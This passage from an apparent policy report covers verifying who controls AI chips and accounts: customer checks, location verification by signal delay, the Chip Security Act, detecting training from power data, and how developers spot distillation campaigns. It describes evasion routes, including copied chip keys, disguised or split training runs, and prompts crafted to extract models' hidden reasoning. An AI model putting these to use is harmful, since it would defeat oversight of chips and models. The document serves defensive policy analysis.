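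Even a perfect ownership register would have helped little in the American smuggling cases. Prosecutors charged the same people they name as the owners of Janford, Hao Global and Earthmade. A distributor who looked up any of these companies would have found the correct owner, in the United States. The companies allegedly hid the customer they were buying for, and ownership registers don't list customers. Registers would be more useful against a buyer like Alder Compute, whose owner is the party that wants the chips.

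### Finding rare frauds among many customers

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when fronts are rare. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to fronts, and its check catches 90% of fronts and wrongly flags 2% of honest accounts. It would flag 45 fronts and 1,999 honest accounts. These numbers are invented, and the assumed accuracy is generous.

Fronts flagged: 50 × 0.90 = 45

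Honest customers flagged: 99,950 × 0.02 = 1,999

The company now has 2,044 flagged accounts, and about one in 45 is a front. If each account takes half a day to investigate, one investigator would need more than four years to check them all. Closing all the flagged accounts would be quicker, but it would cut off 44 honest customers for every front.

A second check can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct, if it is independent of the first. Independent here means that an honest customer who fails the first check is no more likely than any other honest customer to fail the second, and that the same is true of fronts. Applying a second check of the same accuracy to the 2,044 flagged accounts leaves about 40 fronts (45 × 0.90) and 40 honest customers (1,999 × 0.02). About half of the remaining flags are then correct, but the second check misses another four or five fronts.

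| Method | Fronts caught | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 45 | 1,999 | 2.2% |
| Two independent checks, must fail both | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Two overlapping checks, must fail both | 40 | 1,000 | 3.9% |
| Two independent checks, fail either | 49 or 50 | 3,958 | 1.2% |

The third row assumes that half of the honest customers who fail one check also fail the other. This could easily happen, because a small firm in Jakarta that lacks one document will often lack the next. Asking for more paperwork mainly shows that the firm is small. Checking whether its building has enough power for the servers would test something other than paperwork.

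The effect of a check depends on how many times more likely a front is to fail it than an honest customer, a figure called the likelihood ratio. In the example it is 90 divided by 2, or 45. In the company-formation experiment, which is a rough guide to practice, agents ignored or refused 68% of the emails with hints of terrorism and 56% of the baseline ones, a ratio of 1.2. A check that weak would flag more than half of the 100,000 accounts and barely raise the odds that a flagged account is a front. Agents were not trying to run a detection system, so 1.2 is probably a low estimate, but it is far below 45.

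An identity check's alarms are much more likely to be right where fronts are common. Suppose a server maker has 200 new foreign customers placing very large orders, and ten are fronts. The same check flags nine fronts and about four honest companies, so most of its alarms are real, and the seller can investigate all 13. This is a reason to check big hardware orders and leases of hundreds of chips carefully, and not to expect much from identity checks on ordinary accounts for cloud services or closed models, including an armed group's account.

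### Checks that add information

The undercover tests suggest asking who supplies the answer. If the customer does, the check mostly collects documents.

| Check | Who supplies the answer | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| End-use statement or promise | The customer | Sellers and one licensing official accepted false ones |
| Copy of an identity card or licence | The customer | Sellers accepted fakes |
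| Validity of a payment card | The bank | The fake company passed |
| Search of public records | A database | The fictitious buyer raised no suspicion |
| Confirmation of a licence with its issuer | The regulator | Exposed the forgery |
| Site visit before approval | The inspector, and people the inspector calls | Stopped three of four applicants |

An outside source helps only if it has the information the seller needs. The card company could tell the 2009 seller that the card worked, but had no reason to know whether the buyer was real. A bank could reveal far more by confirming how long a customer had held its account and whether large sums had just arrived from abroad. Bank secrecy normally prevents it from telling a supplier, so investigators get this information much later, if at all. A seller can at least see which company paid the invoice. That was the clue when a Turkish car-hire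 firm paid for Islamic State's software.

Ownership records fall in between. An unverified register records only what the customer told a government. A verified register also confirms that the named person exists and agreed to be listed, and it is most useful when the seller compares it with other evidence, such as who signs the contract and who pays.

Site visits have the best record in these tests, and their cost is reasonable for an order worth millions of dollars. They work when the visitor is willing to refuse the order and checks the company's claims with others. For a data centre, the visitor could ask the electricity supplier about the connection and the landlord about the lease, without going through the customer. A call to the landlord might have caught the false leases alleged in the Super Micro case.

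Forms that fail to prevent a fraud can still help prosecutors, because a signed false statement is evidence that the customer lied deliberately. The written acknowledgement about export licences from Hao Global's owner is evidence of this kind, as are the alleged false statements in the Aperia case.

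## Can a chip's location be verified after it is sold?

Visits to the buyer's premises exposed more of GAO's invented companies than document checks did, but a visit shows only what was in the building that day, and the servers can leave the country a week later. Location verification, which uses technical methods to check where a chip is after its sale, would let a seller or regulator repeat the check often without travelling. The research on it is about chips smuggled to China, not about armed groups.

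### Timing a chip's reply

The most promising method times how long a chip takes to answer a message. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, explains how it could work. The regulator needs a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place. The chip needs a private key, a secret number stored inside it that no other chip has. Recent data-centre GPUs already have such keys. The check has four steps:

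1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the result.
3. The landmark uses a matching public key to confirm which chip signed.
4. The landmark notes how long the round trip took.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Only the landmark's clock matters, so the owner gains nothing by changing the time on the server that holds the chip.

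Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, a figure that the LessWrong post *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location* also uses. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

greatest distance in kilometres = 100 × round trip in milliseconds

Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore gets the chip's reply after 8 milliseconds. The chip must be within 800 kilometres of Singapore, so it cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away.

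| Place | Distance from Singapore | Shortest possible round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 ms |
| Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island | 1,980 km | 20 ms |
| Hong Kong | 2,600 km | 26 ms |

Signals travel faster through air or space than through glass, but a reply from Hong Kong would take 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

Now suppose the chip is secretly in Hong Kong and its reply takes 35 milliseconds. This shows only that the chip is within 3,500 kilometres of the landmark, a range that includes both Hong Kong and Kuala Lumpur. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could take just as long to reply if its signal took a detour, the network was busy or the chip was slow to sign. These all add delay, but nothing can make the signal travel faster than light, so the method gives a maximum distance but no minimum. As Erich Grunewald of the think tank explains in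 Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than it should be.

A quick reply therefore rules out distant locations, but a slow one does not prove smuggling. According to the LessWrong post, congestion would cause false alarms if a regulator set a fixed time limit. Repeating the check should remove many of them, because one quick reply is enough to clear a chip. The regulator would have good reason to ask why if a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur never replied in under 26 milliseconds during a month of checks.

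Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must be inside every landmark's circle. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test that compared a rented machine's true location with 11 false ones around the world. The measured times were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones, but not the other two, so a regulator relying on that test alone could have accepted a false location.

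IAPS estimates that such methods can locate a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 kilometres. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always enough near a border. Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast, is about 250 kilometres from Taipei, so a landmark in Taipei would need to receive a chip's reply within 2.5 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in Fuzhou.

### The key, the landmarks and the chips that stay silent

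A landmark can confirm that a reply used a particular key, but the check assumes that the key is still inside the chip. If someone copied the key onto a small device in Kuala Lumpur, the device could reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel argue in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a person with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each GPU by tiny physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

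The landmarks have to be trustworthy too. Anyone who controls one can report false times, and even accurate times are misleading if the landmark's recorded location is wrong. In the test with 11 false addresses, one of the 169 computers that supplied timings gave a physically impossible result, apparently because its registered location was wrong. That result could be discarded because it conflicted with the others.

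Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that private fibre lines can also make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not. This works if a regulator converts delay into distance using the ordinary speed of internet traffic, which is well below the speed of light in fibre. The formula above is much safer because it uses the physical limit, but it gives larger circles, so the regulator needs more landmarks close to the chips.

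A chip can respond to a location check only when it is running and connected, so the method is of little use during shipping and storage, when some of the diversion alleged in the court cases took place. Physical trackers can cover part of this period. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion.

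A smuggled chip is unlikely to respond to location checks, because its new owner can keep it off the outside network. The regulator would have to detect it by its failure to respond, which requires a register of which chips should respond and from where, and a deadline for each new chip's first response. IAPS recommends a central register, as do Avellar and Grunewald, but none exists yet.

### Physical inspection and the other methods

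An inspector can open a server, compare serial numbers with the sales records and switch the machine on. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective but expensive, and suggest reserving it for high-risk exports. After the dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case, they advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone who meets them, test that machines work and look for tampering with the stickers. Inspectors also need to know which chips should be there. BIS has records of shipments, but most companies do not have to give it an inventory of what they hold.

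The US government has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, nearly twice its 2026 budget. Avellar and Grunewald still expect a shortage of resources, and suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, which it does not yet do.

BIS could also choose serial numbers at random and require the owner to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office for inspection within 24 to 48 hours. This would catch large diversions with few requests. If a company had diverted a tenth of its chips and BIS asked for 30, the chance that the company still had all 30 would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. Removing a few chips should be manageable, since data centres already replace faulty ones. Avellar and Grunewald report that about 0.45% of the GPUs in one group of 1,056 needed replacing each year.

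Researchers disagree about how secure this method is. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about a study he wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections were among the methods that fell short on security.

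| Method | Rating by Avellar and Grunewald | Passes CSET's four criteria | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | High | Yes | Cost, and staged premises |
| Returning chosen chips | High | No | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
| Signal delay | High | Yes | Works only on running, connected chips |
| Video inspection | Medium | No | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Documents and company declarations | Low | Not among the five kinds of method studied | Forgery |
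| Inventory software | Not rated | No | Falls short on security |

Satellite positioning is accurate to within 3 to 100 metres, far more precise than signal delay, but IAPS says that anyone can fake it with about $200 of equipment. It also works poorly inside data centres.

The CSET study simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods that passed. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. The result depends on the simulations' assumptions, and Feldgoise says signal delay has serious limitations, so his team would keep inspections for following up suspicious cases. That division of work is sensible because a chip that replies slowly or not at all gives the inspector a particular building to visit.

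Verifying location by signal delay costs little by the standards of the chip trade. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald put the software alone at under $1 million and a network of landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the price in the Earthmade case, $12.5 million would buy about 44 eight-chip H100 servers.

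### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced a location tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and at first offered it as an optional way for customers to monitor their chips. A small program on the customer's server collects data on the health, integrity and inventory of its GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system combines these data with signal delay and other measurements to estimate where the GPUs are. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) adds that a certificate built into each chip during manufacture signs the data before they go to Nvidia's server.

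On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared at a Senate hearing on export controls. Nvidia will use the information in audits by the US government. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more than that, so the tool covers only a small part of the market.

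Nvidia also promised physical inspections after delivery. It has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. None of these reports gives a deadline for installation, the system's error rate, the number of landmarks or Nvidia's definition of a neocloud.

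Many of the buyers in the smuggling cases, such as Janford and Hao Global, were not cloud companies, so under this definition the requirement would not have covered them. The requirement should be more effective against a foreign neocloud like Megaspeed. If Megaspeed's GPUs ran the program, Nvidia could compare the number responding from Malaysia and Indonesia with the number it had sold.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in the results, since it could lose a customer over a failed check. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company called the diversion found by authorities and journalists "insignificant" and tiny compared with the computing capacity China already has. Tavenner cites a very uncertain estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, over five times the highest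 total from the prosecutions. By early December, according to a headline in CafeF, Huang had acknowledged that some chips were diverted to China. The system would be easier to trust if BIS had regular access to the raw data than if Nvidia audited its own sales.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026, and Rehman (2026) quotes this version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable, reliable verification of whether a chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern".

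The bill would also require chip makers to report credible information about diversion and the department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that excludes consumer hardware and edge devices, which are small computers that run AI outside data centres. If the final text keeps that exclusion, the bill would probably not cover the AI modules used in drones.

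The bill leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department, although it is known as a tracking law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip. Rehman objects that the inspections are only "periodic", which would permit visits on dates the owner knows in advance. She says she has no legal training, but the Super Micro case supports her point. Company attestations look even weaker, because diverters have already signed false statements about end use.

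As of 4 December 2026 the bill was not law. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that day that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chips and chip-making equipment. Leaders had not yet published the final text, and the defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, still had to pass. Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed little. She reported that the department would require a mechanism for either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Inventory tools failed the CSET criteria, so the law could take effect without producing the kind of check the researchers recommend.

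The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him the opposite in private. According to Newsroom America, he recalled their reaction to the technical questions as "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation.

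There is better evidence that the method is feasible. Avellar and Grunewald note that researchers have built a basic version for the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a report that Alphabet uses something similar to locate its own AI chips. Nvidia now requires some customers to use its own tool. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls the trade groups' demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" a Catch-22 because the groups oppose the deployment that would provide that validation.

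Location verification is therefore hard to dismiss as infeasible, but it is still partly untested. Alphabet has no reason to fake the location of its own chips, whereas a smuggler has millions of dollars at stake and physical access to the hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act a Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This is a good reason to expect the method to deter large operations, but it applies much less to a single server.

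### Fears of hidden controls

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" (hidden means of access or control) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches (means of disabling a chip remotely), and argued that building them in would give hackers an opening.

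When a chip's location is checked by signal delay, the landmark server receives a signed number and a time, which do not reveal the owner's data or the programs on the chip. IAPS describes the method as a way for owners to prove roughly where their chips are, not as a way to monitor owners without their cooperation. Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. The draft that CSIS describes also prohibits features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process.

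These assurances apply to the present bill, but Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce another next year that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* (2025) describes his earlier plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. IAPS discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip whose location the regulator could not confirm. Chinese buyers may suspect that location checks are a first step towards remote control, which American lawmakers and researchers have openly proposed. Foreign buyers outside China may share the worry and prefer a supplier beyond the reach of American law.

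Location checks also add a security risk. Operators often keep GPU servers off the public internet, so they would have to open a channel for the landmark's messages, and any channel can have flaws. Restricting it to short signed replies would keep the risk low. Fleet Intelligence raises a larger privacy question because it collects more data, including power use, temperature and system configuration, according to CafeF. A cloud company may not want its supplier to know how busy its machines are.

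### A chip in the right place with the wrong user

Even a perfect location check would not identify the person using the chip. A GPU in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out. A chip that should be in Singapore but cannot be verified there is still worth investigating, whoever the tenant is. The article therefore goes too far in concluding that location data would need so much supporting information and international cooperation that tracking is not feasible at scale.

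The chips that INF Tech and Tencent reportedly rented would have passed every location check. Better checks could increase such rentals by making smuggling riskier, which would give Chinese companies more reason to rent. Stopping them would then depend on the November 2026 rule on remote access.

The method adds little against an armed group, whether the group has its own server or rents computing power. A group with one server could run an open-weight model offline, and the regulator would see only one more unresponsive chip, perhaps among many that were broken or in storage. If the group rented through a front such as the invented Fir Analytics, Elm Cloud's chips would still respond from Norway.

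## Can usage data show who is behind an account?

Elm Cloud, the invented Norwegian neocloud, would know where the chips are and would also have usage and payment records for its tenant, Fir Analytics. A company can often tell from such records what a customer is doing and which accounts belong together, but it can seldom name the organisation behind them. The published tests concern AI training, and most of the published investigations concern Chinese developers. The claims below about armed groups are inferred from how small customers usually behave.

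### What cloud companies and model developers can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, sets out what cloud companies record without reading a customer's code or data.

| Information | Examples | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card, internet address, login times | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type of chip, hours used | Hardly at all |
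| Measurements of the cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Only by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| Measurements of each server | How busy the chips and their memory are | The same |
| Content | Code, training data | Cloud companies do not normally look at it |

The customer supplies most of the information that identifies it. The records that are hard to falsify describe only the work.

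The developer of a closed model also has the customer's account, payment and login details, unless the customer comes through another company's platform. It receives every prompt and answer too, and prompts can contain names, places and languages that a cloud company would never see.

### Telling training from other work

During a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, communicate with each other in regular patterns and exchange little data with the internet. A service that answers users' requests constantly receives and sends data, and its load rises and falls with demand.

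Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies first use billing data to calculate the most computation each customer could have done, by multiplying the chips' rated speed by the hours rented. This rules out large training runs for nearly all customers. The company would ask the remaining customers what they were running, compare the answers with its measurements and investigate any mismatch. In 2024, the best programs for sorting AI workloads by type were about 95% accurate on data from a research cluster. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an honest customer to a regulator.

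Newer tests have done better. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw and temperature, taken once a second. The researchers ran 162 workloads on nine types of GPU. The program correctly identified whether a chip was training a model 98.2% of the time, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of the workloads that were not training. It did much worse on the hardest cases, in which the researchers had disguised the training in ways that were new to the program.

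A cloud company can trust usage data when it suspects a tenant, because the tenant does not control the machine. The data is less reliable when the cloud company itself is under suspicion, because its own software reports it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a sensor around the power cable of an H200, the only chip they tested. They told training, serving and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Disguising the training slowed it by 28% to 69%.

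Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single power meter for a whole building could detect AI training, since putting a sensor on every chip would be laborious. Chips in a training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results, roughly once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them. The method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise they found hid the runs in most five-minute samples, but a full day of readings still exposed 87% of the runs. In small experiments, that disguise also required about two to four times as much computing to train a model equally well. All the power data were simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

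These results make it plausible that a regulator could detect a large undeclared training run even if the operator lied. They don't help with the exemption for recommender systems in the November 2026 rule, because companies train those systems too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that training and serving may become harder to tell apart as developers use more computing to adapt finished models and produce each answer.

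None of the methods identifies the tenant. A training run for Tencent could produce the same readings as one of the same size for a Japanese university.

### Work spread over several providers

If a customer divides a training run among several cloud companies, each sees only part of it. Suppose a company rents 300 H100s from each of three suppliers in different countries. Each supplier sees about 4.7 million TPP, below the rule's threshold of 12 million, although the total is 14.2 million. BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres that work as a single system, but an operator can't report a link it doesn't know about.

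*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that cloud companies might detect a training run divided among clusters from the volume of data leaving each one and the internet addresses it goes to, but that this would be difficult unless they shared information. But some newer training methods need clusters to exchange very little data. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

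Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They think cloud companies can already observe enough to catch work that customers have split up to avoid a rule. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this depends on each company being able to classify the work on its own chips.

If the three suppliers reported their larger tenants to one body, it could add up the chips and notice when the same bank account or owner appeared under different names. Heim and colleagues want any such exchange to protect customers' confidentiality. To do this, each company could submit account numbers in a coded form that reveals only the matches. Cloud companies would also need to know that competition law allows them to share customer details.

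Splitting a training run across suppliers becomes harder as the run grows. By the earlier arithmetic, a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would occupy 43 data centres, each just under the BIS threshold. Heim's team thinks a customer would struggle to find even ten suppliers with enough capacity for a leading model, let alone use them all unnoticed. That argument doesn't apply to smaller runs that fit in two or three data centres.

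### How model developers link accounts

Model developers mostly look for groups of accounts that one party controls. Anthropic described the main signals in February 2026, and each also has an innocent explanation.

| Signal | What Anthropic saw | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Linked payments | DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods | An employer pays for its staff |
| Common infrastructure | Requests came from related internet addresses | An office, a university or a mobile network |
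| Synchronised traffic | Many accounts were active in a coordinated pattern | Software that runs on a schedule |
| Repetitive prompts | Tens of thousands of similar requests aimed at one ability | A popular app that adds the same instruction to every request |

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send this prompt once, but thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data.

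Activity on a single account may reveal nothing. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from about 4,000 users, an average of four each, which is fewer than an ordinary user might send in an afternoon. OpenAI found the campaign because the prompts followed a common pattern of trying to make its models reveal their normally hidden reasoning.

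Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs trained to recognise requests that try to extract Claude's reasoning. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates from early evidence that they have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage classifier, along with account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* puts the system's false-positive rate below 0.1%. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue.

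A classifier can block a type of request without anyone knowing who sent it, which makes false names much less useful. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction in extraction may be smaller than the measured one. Even a low error rate can affect many people. If the 0.1% rate applied to single requests, a service that handled 100 million a day could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them.

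### Naming the organisation

Accounts that share a payment card and a server may have only a reseller in common. To attribute a group of accounts to a laboratory, investigators need evidence that links them to that laboratory specifically.

Anthropic cited such evidence in February, including request metadata that matched Moonshot's senior staff. Prompts can help too. Anthropic described a group that used Claude to spy on Ukrainian and European governments. One operator spoke Russian and used a distinctive online name, and the choice of targets suggested Russian state espionage. Anthropic considers this conclusion consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking team that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. It also warns against inferring a state sponsor from the skill of an attack, since one person using AI can now do work that once took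 a team of specialists.

OpenAI has published less. It attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it could not tell whether all the activity was related. As Johnson notes, it gave no technical evidence. The attribution may be correct, but outsiders cannot assess it without such evidence. Moonshot denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

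Detection took up to four weeks in that case. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July, and the company says it had fully stopped the campaign by 28 July, three days after the peak. By then the number of suspicious users had grown to 15,000. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Developers caught both of these campaigns, and nobody knows how long the ones they missed have lasted.

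### What companies tell one another

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* compares this to the cybersecurity industry, where companies routinely swap details of attacks. Anthropic says it also sends technical indicators, the traces that identify an operation, to cloud companies and the authorities. OpenAI passed its July findings to the forum and government channels, and worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts that had reached its models through their services.

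Sharing account details between developers is most useful against a reseller, which can replace a banned account at one developer while its accounts at others keep running. If Anthropic passes on a payment card or server address, OpenAI can search for it the same day. But the reported exchange is about distillation. A neocloud in Jakarta has to ask other suppliers itself whether one of them has just evicted its new tenant.

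### A small customer with ordinary usage

Suppose again that Fir Analytics rents 50 H100s from Elm for an armed group, which uses them to run an open-weight model that translates and writes propaganda. Fir pays on time, and its chips are busiest in the daytime. Heim's size filter would not flag Fir, because it looks for customers capable of large training runs. Elm's other measurements would show only a small company serving a model.

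| Signal | Would it help Elm? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions match | Sometimes | A director, payer or user has to appear on a list under a name that Fir also gives |
| Payment link | Yes, if someone has already exposed another front | The same account or payer may appear in both cases |
| Login location | Sometimes | Regular logins from a war zone would not fit a Dubai analytics firm, but honest firms also have staff abroad |
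| Chips, hours and power | No | They match those of other small customers |
| Training detection | No | The group is running a finished model |
| Synchronised accounts | No | Fir needs only one |

A payment link is probably the best of these signals, but Elm would need a bank, a police force or another supplier to tell it which accounts to look for. A suspicious login location is weaker evidence, because fronts are so rare that most of the customers it flagged would be honest.

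Usage records may be more useful after a group has been exposed by other means. If police traced a payment to Fir, Elm's logs could show when the rental began, which addresses connected to it and whether the same payer had other accounts. Heim's team gives such reconstruction as one reason to keep records.

If the group used a closed model instead, the model's developer would see the propaganda. But journalists, researchers and content moderators also ask models to translate extremist texts, so a prompt that names a group doesn't show that the user is a member.

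### Objections on privacy, secrecy and fairness

Measurements can reveal a customer's data even if they don't record it directly. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered a model's design, and even users' text, from physical signals and similar traces. Detecting training takes far less detail than that. Kimpson's method needs about two readings a second, while Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor took ten million a second. Model developers can't limit what they collect in the same way, because their best evidence is the prompts. They can have software scan the traffic and limit human reading to flagged accounts, but customers have to trust them to do so.

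*Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines challenges under the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and First Amendment, which protects speech. Customers outside the United States have less protection. Heim's team notes that a US surveillance law compelled Microsoft to give the government access to at least 42,000 accounts in 2022. Foreign companies may fear the same for their usage records. The team proposes that cloud companies report customers in allied countries to those countries' own governments, and only when they have grounds for suspicion.

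Usage records are also commercially sensitive because they can show when a company is training a new model and how large the model is, and some cloud companies sell competing models or own stakes in their customers' rivals. Defenders of monitoring answer that cloud companies already hold these records for billing and maintenance, so the danger comes from sharing them. Some chips can run work in a sealed mode that lets a customer prove a particular fact about the work without revealing the rest, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested this for checking compliance.

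Mistakes would do the most harm to people in poor countries. Where few people have international bank cards, several may share one or buy access through a reseller, and a mobile operator may route thousands of customers through a single internet address. These customers can look like a network of fraudulent accounts to a developer. Heim proposes exempting small customers, which would protect most of these people and also Fir. A company can instead ask questions before it closes an account, cap usage while it waits for answers and let customers appeal.

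Rules based on behaviour are fairer than rules based on payment or location. A student in Lagos who buys access through a reseller does not send thousands of prompts designed to extract Claude's reasoning, so a distillation classifier should not flag her. But it would not flag an armed group that uses a model for translation either, because the group's usage looks much like hers.
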